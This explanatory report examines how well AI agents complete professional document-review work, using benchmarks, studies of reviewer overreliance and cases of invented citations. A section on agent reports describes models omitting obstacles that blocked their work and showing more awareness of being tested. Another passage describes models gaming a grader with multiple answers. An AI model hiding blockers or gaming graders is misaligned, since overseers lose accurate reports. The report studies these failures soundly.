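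Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for all of Opus's lost points, more than 90% of Astra's and more than 80% of Terra's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%. Opus's overall score of 98% implies that it earned only about half of the available credit on the two line-following tasks. A firm that knew only the overall score would have no reason to expect this weakness, which matters greatly for callouts on drawings.

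Repeating a task often produced the same failures. For Terra and three weaker models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. A manager who ran the same agent twice and compared the results would miss any item it misread the same way both times.

The leading models scored two to three points higher when Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code and viewing images. The cost of an attempt also fell, from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus and from $0.17 to about $0.09 for Terra. A program can read a spreadsheet's exact values from the file without interpreting a picture of the screen, but a scanned drawing has no such values.

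### Obstacles that the agent knows about

An agent can report a problem it notices, such as a file it failed to open, but not a misreading it is unaware of. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's newest models, released in November 2026, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

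OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers omissions from an agent's report under the heading "Blocker Deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the harness affects how candid an agent's report is. A firm that runs the same model in its own harness may not see the same reduction.

In a document review, such an omission can hide the reason for a wrong answer. If the agent can't open Amendment 3 but writes "Door 214 complies" without mentioning the problem, the architect has no reason to read the amendment.

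The tests may also understate the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), who discusses this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, it will leave more out of its reports in ordinary work than the results suggest, but OpenAI's finding doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra does this.

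Instructions are still worth adding, because they take little effort and an agent can easily report an obstacle it knows about. They will probably help less with misread figures, since the agent believes those figures are correct.

### How well do people catch the errors?

When the agent doesn't flag a mistake, the firm depends on its reviewer to catch it. Several experiments suggest that professionals often accept a wrong answer from an AI system, even when they have the material to correct it.

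*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one task, consultants had to choose which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. About 84% of those who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who could use GPT-4.

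The spreadsheet resembles the old clause 2.4, and the interview notes resemble Amendment 3. The consultants had both documents, but GPT-4 made the wrong answer more persuasive. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well have used the notes correctly. But the experiment also measured how people respond to a plausible wrong answer, and a better model doesn't necessarily change that response.

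Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
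|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a firm that looked only at those cases would see little benefit in using an expensive reviewer. Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading an X-ray is a different skill from checking a contract, so the percentages may not apply to document work.

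*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks. Some used OpenAI's o1-preview, some used Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources and bases its answers on them, and some had no AI. Both tools made the students considerably more productive on most of the tasks. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as those without AI, while those who used o1-preview handed in more.

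This is encouraging for tools that show their sources. But the two tools also differed in their models and search methods, so the trial doesn't show how much the sources themselves helped. The productivity figures cover the whole task and don't separate out any time the students spent checking.

### Do citations make checking easier?

A citation to an exact page saves the reviewer from searching for the evidence, which is a large part of the difficulty. People did much better on the MADQA questions when they received the evidence pages than when they had to find them. They were answering questions, not checking an agent's answers, but a reviewer with the right pages should have a similar advantage.

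The agent's explanation can cancel some of this benefit. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Some received passages from a search, some a language model's explanation, and some both. Those given only the explanation worked faster than those given only the passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Those given both did no better than those given only the passages.

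People therefore saved time partly by trusting the model. A reviewer could guard against this by reading the cited pages before the agent's conclusion, although the experiment didn't test that order. Si and colleagues also tried having the model argue both for and against each claim. This reduced the excessive trust, but people still didn't do significantly better than with the search passages alone.

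Citations help less when the evidence is incomplete. An agent that never opened Amendment 3 can still cite the old clause 2.4 correctly, and a reviewer who follows the citation will find the words "60 minutes". To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to ask what else might apply. A list of the files the agent did and did not open would help more than another citation to the old clause.

Long lists of false alarms, such as agents produced in submittal reviews, also take up time that the reviewer could spend on this question.

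### Two documented cases

In 2025, lawyers from two American firms filed a brief with invented legal authorities in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other, who put the material into the brief. According to special master Michael Wilner's order that May, nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

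Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, at first found the brief persuasive. He discovered the problem when he looked up the cited cases to learn more. After he asked about two of the citations, the lawyers removed them and sent a new version that still had at least six errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

A quick check would probably have exposed the problem, because nine of the 27 citations were wrong. A lawyer who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong citation. If only one had been wrong, the same check would have had a 19% chance of finding it. Spot checks can therefore reveal careless work, but they usually miss a single silent error in an otherwise sound review.

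The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar failure with a report for the Australian government, which had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. The report reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The government published it in July 2025. That October, the Associated Press reported that the report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the government had caught the faulty references before publication.

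Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. One of the first was a book attributed to a law professor at the same university, on a subject outside the professor's field. Rudge found the book implausible because he knew the professor's work, which a general reviewer would not have known.

Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the report disclosed that the firm had used a language model, but Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors. The government said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

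Both cases were failures of AI-assisted drafting, and neither is known to have involved an agent working through a project folder. Invented sources are also among the easiest errors to prove, because a reader can look for the source and find nothing. A citation to a superseded clause would pass that check, because the clause can still be found. Such errors are less likely to become public, so the known cases can't show how common they are.

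## How often do current agents complete whole professional tasks?

The less often an agent gets the whole task right, the more a reviewer has to catch. Several tests measure this by having an agent produce a finished memo, spreadsheet or report from a folder of files. In late 2026, the best agents pass between 16% and 84% of these tasks, depending on the test. Leading models score higher on browser-based office tasks, at 98%.

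### How the same answers can score 98% and 26%

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent had to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing in the files showed one restaurant as open, but an email confirmed a private party there that evening. Another restaurant had a free table only at a more distant branch. The agent also had to name the files that settled the budget and the timing.

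Agents chose the right restaurant in 98% of 846 attempts but met all nine criteria in only 26%. In most of the other attempts (518), they failed only because they did not name the required sources. Nearly all of the answers would be good enough for someone choosing where to eat, but a professional reviewer needs the sources.

ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. They are not professional work, but a typical workspace holds 188 files, some of them out of date. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Nineteen models made 84,600 attempts between 7 November and 2 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%.

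GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks. It failed all three on about a quarter of tasks, so a second or third try would not have helped on those.

The choice of harness affected scores about as much as the choice of leading model. Among the five best models, scores typically differed by 7.9 points between models in the same harness and by 9.6 points between harnesses for the same model.

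### One missed criterion in a legal memo

The two ways of scoring can give very different results for legal work. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's files and a piece of work to produce (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026).

LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example task based on the fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The agent reviews eight important contracts and related documents, finds the clauses that take effect when the company changes hands, assesses the risks and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. The files contain nine planted legal issues, and the memo must meet all 57 criteria for the agent to pass the task.

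Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 120 private tasks from this benchmark. On 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon passed the most tasks, 27.1%, although it met 96.3% of the criteria.

Small failure rates compound across criteria, as they do across the steps of a long task. If an agent had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others, it would meet all 57 criteria of the takeover memo only about 12% of the time. Gemini's actual pass rate is higher, perhaps because its misses cluster in certain tasks or because other tasks have fewer criteria.

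In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria and passed 14.2% of the tasks. That test used a different harness and grader, so the difference from Gemini's result does not measure progress.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies faults in the test, because one criterion that no agent can meet makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey has since removed 17 such criteria. Vals AI found that the test's software dropped tracked changes when it read the agents' Word files, so the language models that graded the work had no record of which text the agents had inserted or deleted.

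The pass rate also treats all omissions alike. A memo fails whether it overlooks a clause allowing the main customer to leave or omits a minor detail. The 27.1% is the share of memos that needed no correction against the list, and it does not measure how many of the others would have harmed the client.

### Longer projects and larger folders

Sun, Han and colleagues built *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) from projects that professionals had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer that holds the input files and the software used in that profession. It might have to deliver a financial workbook, a 3D model or cutting instructions for a machine tool. Programs score most of the work against a reference that the agent cannot see. Many tasks also set a condition that the work must meet before anything else counts. For example, cutting instructions that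 would cause a collision score zero, however accurate the finished shape would be.

In June 2026 the best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of those in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks newer models on a revised set of 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, or 77.4% with partial credit. The two rankings share no models and use different task sets, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better agents.

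Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one older system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. The researchers conclude that agents lack professional knowledge more than the ability to carry out steps. They also note that agents often wrote their own scripts when the task called for specialist software. But Claude Code is built around text commands, which may partly explain that habit.

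AA-Briefcase tests agents on projects that run for several weeks, such as a data-science project or a review of banking operations. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the 91 tasks draw on nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Some of the files contradict one another. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria of any model but met all of a task's criteria on only 3% of the tasks, about three of the 91.

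Weaker models often missed relevant files or delivered nothing. Stronger models more often delivered work that left out a requirement from the request or the files.

Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files an agent had to read to meet each criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Having to read more files lowers the score, but these models failed nearly half of the criteria even when they had no other files to read. The criteria that need many files may also be harder in other ways, so the search itself may explain only part of the 15-point difference.

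Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with an Elo rating of 1811. Elo ratings compare models with one another but do not measure how many tasks a model completed. There appears to be no newer figure to replace the 3%.

### Requirements hidden in the messages

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests AI agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals spent five to ten days building each of its 33 project folders, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Mercor created the test and also sells training data for AI models.

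Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in January 2026, at 24.0%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of rankings that includes models from November, now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%. That figure is probably the share of tasks passed on a single attempt, the measure Mercor used for its September ranking.

Agents have clearly improved at this kind of work, but Mercor also changed the test. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026) that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Mercor also published the original tasks and sells others written by the same network of experts, so developers may have trained their models on similar material.

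A second change made the test stricter. Mercor discovered in July that some models scored higher by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The old grader gave credit if the right answer was present, even alongside wrong ones. A banker who received one valuation based on the average and another based on the median would still have to work out which to use. The new grader gives no credit for such responses, and some older models lost more than 20% of their score. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6%.

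Artificial Analysis has fixed a similar problem in its version of Harvey's legal test. A memo that meets every criterion now gets no credit if it also contains a serious fabrication.

In the revised APEX-Agents, the information that settles an ambiguity is often in an email or an earlier spreadsheet. Agents are told that such files may contain useful context, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of their runs. They did much better when they searched, so a large part of their problem was not searching. An agent makes the same mistake if it never checks the clinic's folder for amendments.

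Some agents searched the messages on one attempt at a task but not on the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, but it passed all four attempts on only 56.3% of the tasks.

A high score on one test is a poor predictor of a high score on another, even within a profession. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.1% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is corporate law, but passes only 5.0% of the tasks in Vals AI's run of Harvey's test. GPT-6 Astra, which leads ShellBench, passes 7.1% of the Harvey tasks. The small model Muse Ember passes 25.0%, at 12 cents a task. A law firm could easily pick an unsuitable model if it relied on general reputation.

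In all of these tests, the agent mostly works from a folder whose contents don't change. In an office, a colleague may send a revised figure after the agent has started. ORGWorld and *CoworkerBench* (2026) add simulated colleagues to represent this. According to *CoworkerBench*, ORGWorld's colleagues follow prewritten scripts. Scripts make it easier to repeat a test under the same conditions, but a scripted colleague may respond poorly to a question the designers did not expect.

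### How do agents compare with people?

Most of these tests have no human baseline, and a person might also miss one of 57 criteria, so it is hard to know how far a pass rate of 27% or 46% falls below that of a competent professional.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) compares AI models' work with professionals' work. Its tasks are based on the work of people in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts choose the version they prefer without knowing which one the AI produced, but the preferred version can still contain a mistake.

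Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses the same tasks to compare models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, nine points ahead of Muse Wonder Full. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus would win about 51% of their comparisons, so the two are practically tied.

Mercor reports that Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks and 75.8% on 132 new tasks that Mercor's experts wrote. Mercor does not define these percentages, but the drop suggests that the new tasks are harder or that models have adapted to the public ones.

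Agents compare better with people when the task is only to find a fact. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three AI products 902 questions about the contents of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, such as a value in a table or the text of a page header. Human annotators answered most of the same questions after going through each file once. The table shows the percentage of required facts that the answers contained.

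| File type | Best model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 91.5 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 78.6 |
| PowerPoint | 86.6 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 68.3 |
| Excel | 72.6 (GPT-5.5) | 45.9 |

In Shaik and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 (68.7) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.3) both scored well below the annotators on Word files, and Gemini also scored below them on PowerPoint files. These results contradict the paper's claim that all three models beat the annotators on every file type. The annotators had general office skills but no special expertise, and only one person answered each question. Careful professionals with more time would probably have done better.

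The same products did worse on expert questions. These 120 questions require the kind of analysis an accountant or supply-chain manager might do, and a complete answer contains about 45 separate facts. GPT-5.5 supplied 59.3% of the required facts, and its most expensive setting raised this to 63.1%. The researchers call this performance "sub-expert", but no experts answered these questions, so the test does not show how far the models fall short of experts. Newer models have since replaced all three.

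### Document errors, missed instructions and safety failures

Mistakes that lower a score by the same amount can need different remedies. In one financial task, a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million, but the annual report had $2,977 million. Another model listed the previous year's figures as unavailable, although they were in one of the documents. Both are document-handling failures that better parsing or search might prevent.

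The request gave a third model the right formula for forecasting a travel company's revenue, but the model added 4% annual growth that nobody had asked for. Better access to the files would not have prevented this error. The missing sources in the restaurant task also look like a failure to follow the request, because nearly all of those agents had reached the right answer. However, Koc and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the grades which files an agent read.

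ShellBench also has safety criteria, which require the agent to avoid harmful or prohibited steps, such as revealing private information in an email. The published totals imply that about 70% of the failed attempts missed only correctness criteria, 9% only safety criteria and 20% both. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, and a firm that checks only whether the answer is right would accept them.

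Some of these safety failures are omissions. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the plan did not allow for picking up a child from school. That is serious, but it is more like overlooking a contract requirement than leaking a client's data.

The safety figures are also less certain than the others. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Human annotators who reviewed a sample of its decisions agreed with 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. The true safety failure rate may therefore be lower than reported.

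### Which professions are well measured?

Law, finance and software engineering have the most tests. Harvey's benchmark alone contains 1,749 tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. Even in these fields, the tests don't give a single completion rate for the whole profession. The table shows the best current results on several specialised tests. Mercor lists the accounting, customer-support and engineering scores, and Snorkel AI lists the others.

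| Work | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting with ledgers, spreadsheets and PDFs | APEX-Accounting | 71.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Bank customer support with about 700 policy documents | τ³-Banking | 59.8% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Engineering projects | Physical-Engineering's Last Exam | 48.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Legal procedures and evidence | SnorkelLegal | 46.0% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Insurance underwriting from incomplete evidence | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | 30.5% (Grok 4.7) |
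| Financial analysis and compliance | SnorkelFinance 2.0 | 25.1% (Grok 4.6) |
| Building financial models in spreadsheets | MBABench 2.0 | 15.8% (Astra in Codex) |

Agents' results vary widely even within finance. The best published score on OfficeQA Pro, where each answer is a single figure, is 69.0%. On MBABench, where agents must produce a whole working spreadsheet, the best agent passes fewer than one in six tasks. A bank would learn more from the test closest to its own work than from an average of all the tests.

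The top three models on APEX-Accounting score within 1.1 points of one another, well within the margin of nearly five points that Mercor gives for each score.

There is far less evidence about other professions. Sun and colleagues compared 16 earlier tests with their list of 55 professional fields and found that 13 had no coverage. Agents' Last Exam was designed to include every field, but often with very few tasks. Its current public set has 19 tasks in health and medicine, two in education, two in transport and safety, and one in the social sciences. A single task can reveal a weakness but is not enough to estimate how often an agent would fail.

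Even in well-covered professions, many benchmark tasks are invented. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that experts devised the tasks in APEX-Agents and GDPval. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects that freelancers had completed for clients, but most are multimedia work such as design and video, so it provides little evidence about how agents handle contracts or accounts.

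Physical-Engineering's Last Exam is the closest match in the table to checks like the one on door 214. Agents get full project folders and the governing codes, and must produce work that a licensed reviewer would approve. The 85 tasks cover mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering, but not architecture.

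## How can a test show where an agent failed?

A tester can often find the stage at which an agent went wrong by running the same tasks again with one difficulty removed. A pass rate alone shows only how often a firm should expect a faulty review.

### An invented diagnosis

Suppose a firm tests an agent on 100 old reviews whose correct findings it knows. In the first round, the agent gets the original PDFs. In the second, it gets the same documents as carefully parsed text. In the third, it gets only the oracle pages, also as parsed text, so it doesn't have to search for the pages it needs.

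| What the agent receives | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| Full folder, as PDFs | 45% |
| Full folder, parsed | 60% |
| Oracle pages, parsed | 80% |

The results don't quite support blaming extraction for 15 points, search for 20, and reading, combining and reporting for the last 20.

The first gap shows that better parsing helps this agent with these files. It doesn't show that the agent misread the pages in those 15 reviews. Parsing also makes scanned pages searchable, so the agent may have failed to find them. The gap may also understate the harm from poor extraction, since the new parser makes mistakes too.

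The second gap reflects more than search, because an agent given the oracle pages also learns how many pages matter and receives none of the hundreds that don't. An agent that receives Amendment 3 with only four other pages can guess that the amendment is important. A tester can reduce this hint by mixing in similar but irrelevant pages, as CivilCADBench did with its decoys.

The last 20 points could come from misreading, from poor reasoning or from a fault in the test. To narrow this down, the tester can write out the facts for the agent: the specification requires 60 minutes, an amendment raises this to 90, and the door resists fire for 60. If the agent still approves the door, it has failed to combine the facts. If it now rejects the door, it probably had trouble reading the pages.

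The measured effect of each change also depends on the order of the rounds. Suppose the firm adds a fourth round, with the oracle pages as PDFs, and the agent scores 75%. Parsing then adds 15 points with the full folder but only 5 with the oracle pages. Supplying the oracle pages alone adds 30 points, but the two changes together add only 35. If neither change ever turns a correct answer into a wrong one, then either change alone would have been enough in at least 10 of the 100 reviews. For example, an agent may be unable to find a scanned page by keyword but able to read its image when given the page.

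### The same diagnosis on real documents

*OfficeQA Pro* reports all four combinations for three agents, tested in March 2026 on the Treasury Bulletins. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent's model | Full archive, PDFs | Full archive, parsed | Oracle pages, PDFs | Oracle pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
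| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

With Opus, parsing adds 6 points and oracle pages add nearly 13, whichever comes first. With GPT-5.4, the two gains overlap, so parsing adds 20 points with the full archive but about 10 with the oracle pages. A firm using Opus would have gained more from better search, while one using GPT-5.4 would have gained slightly more from better parsing.

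The diagnosis also depends on the harness. When Opus had to answer from the oracle pages in a single call, with web search but none of the agent's other tools, parsed text raised its score by 21 points instead of 6.

The paper's summary considerably understates how much parsing helped ordinary runs, which used the full archive. It gives an average relative gain of 16.1%, which matches the runs with oracle pages. With the full archive, the average rose from 34.1% to 46.6%, a relative gain of 37%.

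After reading the trajectories, the researchers attribute a failure rate of 40% to 50% to parsing errors when agents work from PDFs, yet parsed text raised the scores by only 6 to 20 points. Both can be true because removing one error often exposes another later in the task, and the parsed text still contained errors and left out the charts. A trajectory can show that something went wrong, but the tester has to rerun the task without the error to learn whether the answer would have changed.

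Even with parsed oracle pages, the best agent got about a third of the questions wrong, mostly because it rounded too early or used the wrong formula. Three annotators who had helped build the test also answered 30 questions from a larger set that includes easier ones. Given the exact pages, they averaged 51.1%, while the agents averaged 71.1% from the same PDF pages. The annotators picked figures that were subtly different from the ones the question asked for, used the wrong units, or made typing errors such as 0.8525 for 0.88525. Some of the failures that remain after search and extraction are therefore not specific to AI.

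### Planted defects and clean cases

To test whether an agent can detect mistakes, a tester has to know where the mistakes are. Testers usually plant them, as AEC-Bench does with callouts and cross-references. If an agent misses a planted mistake on a page it has certainly seen, the cause can't be a failure to find the page.

The test also needs clean cases, because an agent that flags everything will catch every defect. Suppose a test has 50 wrong callouts and 50 correct ones, and the agent flags 45 of the wrong ones and five of the correct ones. Nine in ten of its flags are right. A real set of drawings might have 1,000 callouts, of which 10 are wrong. At the same rates, the agent would flag nine wrong callouts and 99 correct ones, so only one flag in twelve would be right. A reviewer who expected nine in ten to be right would soon stop reading the flags.

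Real documents usually contain some mistakes, so an apparent false alarm may point to one that the tester did not know about. An expert should check some of these alarms.

### Changing only the length

To isolate compounding errors, a tester varies the number of steps but keeps the kind of step the same. In the clinic's folder, the tester could use chains of two, four and eight cross-references between equally legible pages. The tester should also add irrelevant pages to the shorter chains so that every test has the same amount of text. Otherwise a lower score on the longer chains could come from the fuller context window instead of the extra steps.

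Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. Counting the agent's own actions would be misleading, because an agent could take 50 actions on a short task by repeatedly failing at one step.

A test can lengthen a task by inserting extra steps, which tests how well the agent gets through a longer chain, or by joining separate tasks, which tests whether it can keep several goals in mind. If an agent passes each of two tasks 90% of the time, it should pass both about 81% of the time when they are joined. A much lower score would suggest that it loses track of one task while working on the other.

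### Right answers without the right evidence

Scoring the cited pages separately from the answer shows when an agent reached the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, an agent might correctly reject a door because the data sheet omits a paint colour, but miss the problem with its fire rating. It would then approve the same door once the manufacturer supplied the colour.

| | Agent cites the whole evidence set | Agent cites only part of it |
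|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Probably a sound finding | Luck, memory or a wrong reason |
| **Wrong answer** | Probably misread or miscombined | Probably missed a page |

The score has to require the whole set of pages, whereas MADQA's requires only one. A citation doesn't prove that the agent used a page, but the trajectory shows whether the agent at least opened it.

An agent may answer questions about public documents from memory instead of reading them. While building OfficeQA Pro, the researchers found that some models could give average forward interest rates for December 1995 without opening any source. They removed every question that the models of the time could answer from memory, but newer models can answer some of the remaining questions from memory too.

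### One success or five in a row?

Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so testers repeat tasks and use three measures:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time and the runs are independent, its pass@1 is 80%. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run every attempt through a reliable check and keep one that works. An architect who sends the agent five similar doors usually has no such check, so pass^5 is more relevant.

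The terms pass@8 and pass^8 are easy to mix up. Khanal and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts 25% of the time, and call this "pass@8", although it is pass^8. Since pass@8 is the rate of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, it can't be lower than pass@1, which was 61%.

These formulas hold for one task. Over a set of tasks, the averages also depend on how the difficulty is spread. In each row below, the agent has a pass@1 of 80%:

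| Set of tasks | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| It always succeeds on half and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest | 99.5% | 53.9% |
| It always succeeds on four-fifths and never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

An agent like the one in the last row would be much easier to manage, because the firm could learn which reviews not to give it. Raising the average pass@1 to the fifth power would wrongly give 32.8% for every row.

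A tester can estimate pass^k from n runs of a task by calculating the chance that k runs drawn at random from those n all succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of eight successes in ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. This estimate is too imprecise to support the paper's interpretation that there is a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula is right on average over many sets of ten runs, but the estimate from a single set jumps from 2.2% to 20% if one more run succeeds.

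### How consistent are current agents?

Consistency seems to improve more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. It measured whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works when instructions are rephrased or tools fail, and can predict when it is likely to be wrong. It concludes that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

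Part of this may come from how they define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.36. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent on this measure, though most users would prefer the improved agent.

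Khanal and colleagues propose another measure, the variance of results on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. The ratio was 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the other six, and they interpret high values as a sign of capability. But a yes-or-no result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the average success rates nearly determine the ratio, and it adds little information beyond them. For Qwen3 32B, which succeeded on 72.7% of short tasks and 48.8% of long ones, this calculation gives the published 1.26.

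Sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does, helps diagnose its failures. If the agent sometimes solves a task, it has the necessary skills and tools but doesn't use them reliably. If it never does, it may lack a skill or a file, or the task may be broken.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows both patterns in newer models. It gave agents each multi-stage analytical task three times and counted an attempt as successful only if every decision was correct. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, meaning it solved each task on either all three attempts or none. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents failed every task at least once, and the same failures recurred, so running those agents again would have helped little.

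### How should a test score the answers?

Exact matching takes few resources, gives consistent results, and suits questions whose answer is one number. The scorer has to accept different ways of writing the same number, such as "90 minutes" and "1.5 hours". Some tests also allow a small error. OfficeQA Pro's strictest setting rejects 543.1 million if the right answer is 543 million, but a tolerance of 0.1% accepts it.

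A test that allows too large a margin of error rewards guessing. Without any documents, the models got under 3% of the questions exactly right, but 17% to 24% of their answers were within 5% of the correct figure. On one question about federal debt, models used another agency's figures and the wrong definition of debt, and still came within about 0.5% of the correct answer. With a 1% margin, the test would have accepted that answer and hidden the wrong source.

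Partial credit shows how far an agent got. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six weighted parts. For example, in a software task about a slow database query, finding the cause earns 0.25, a working fix earns 0.35, and preserving the data and passing the tests earn 0.20 each. But these scores can overstate an agent's success. If each of the five evidence pages for door 214 earned a fifth of the credit, an agent that missed only the amendment would score 80% even though it approved the wrong door.

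When a test turns partial scores into a pass or fail, the threshold matters too. *Claw-Eval* (2026) requires a score of at least 0.75 out of 1 to pass. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 hardly changed the ranking of models by pass^3. At 0.90, the new ranking's correlation with the original fell to 0.74, meaning roughly one pair of models in eight switched order.

Grading memos and explanations requires a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer, and often a language model to apply it. *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards* (Samsami and Sayed, 2026) compared such a judge with a licensed engineer. Three small models answered 70 questions about construction inspection, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The engineer graded 75 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their grades had a rank correlation of 0.77 and were within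 one point of each other for 82.7% of the answers. Claude was stricter by 0.41 points on average.

The judge's grades were close enough to the engineer's to detect large effects, such as the 1.3 to 1.7 points the models gained when given the relevant documents. They are less convincing evidence for the 0.14-point advantage of supplying a whole document instead of retrieved passages, since the judge and the engineer typically differed by 0.60 points on a single answer. Strictness cancels out when the same judge grades both sides, but a preference for one style of answer would not. The study used only one engineer, so it can't show how closely two engineers would have agreed.

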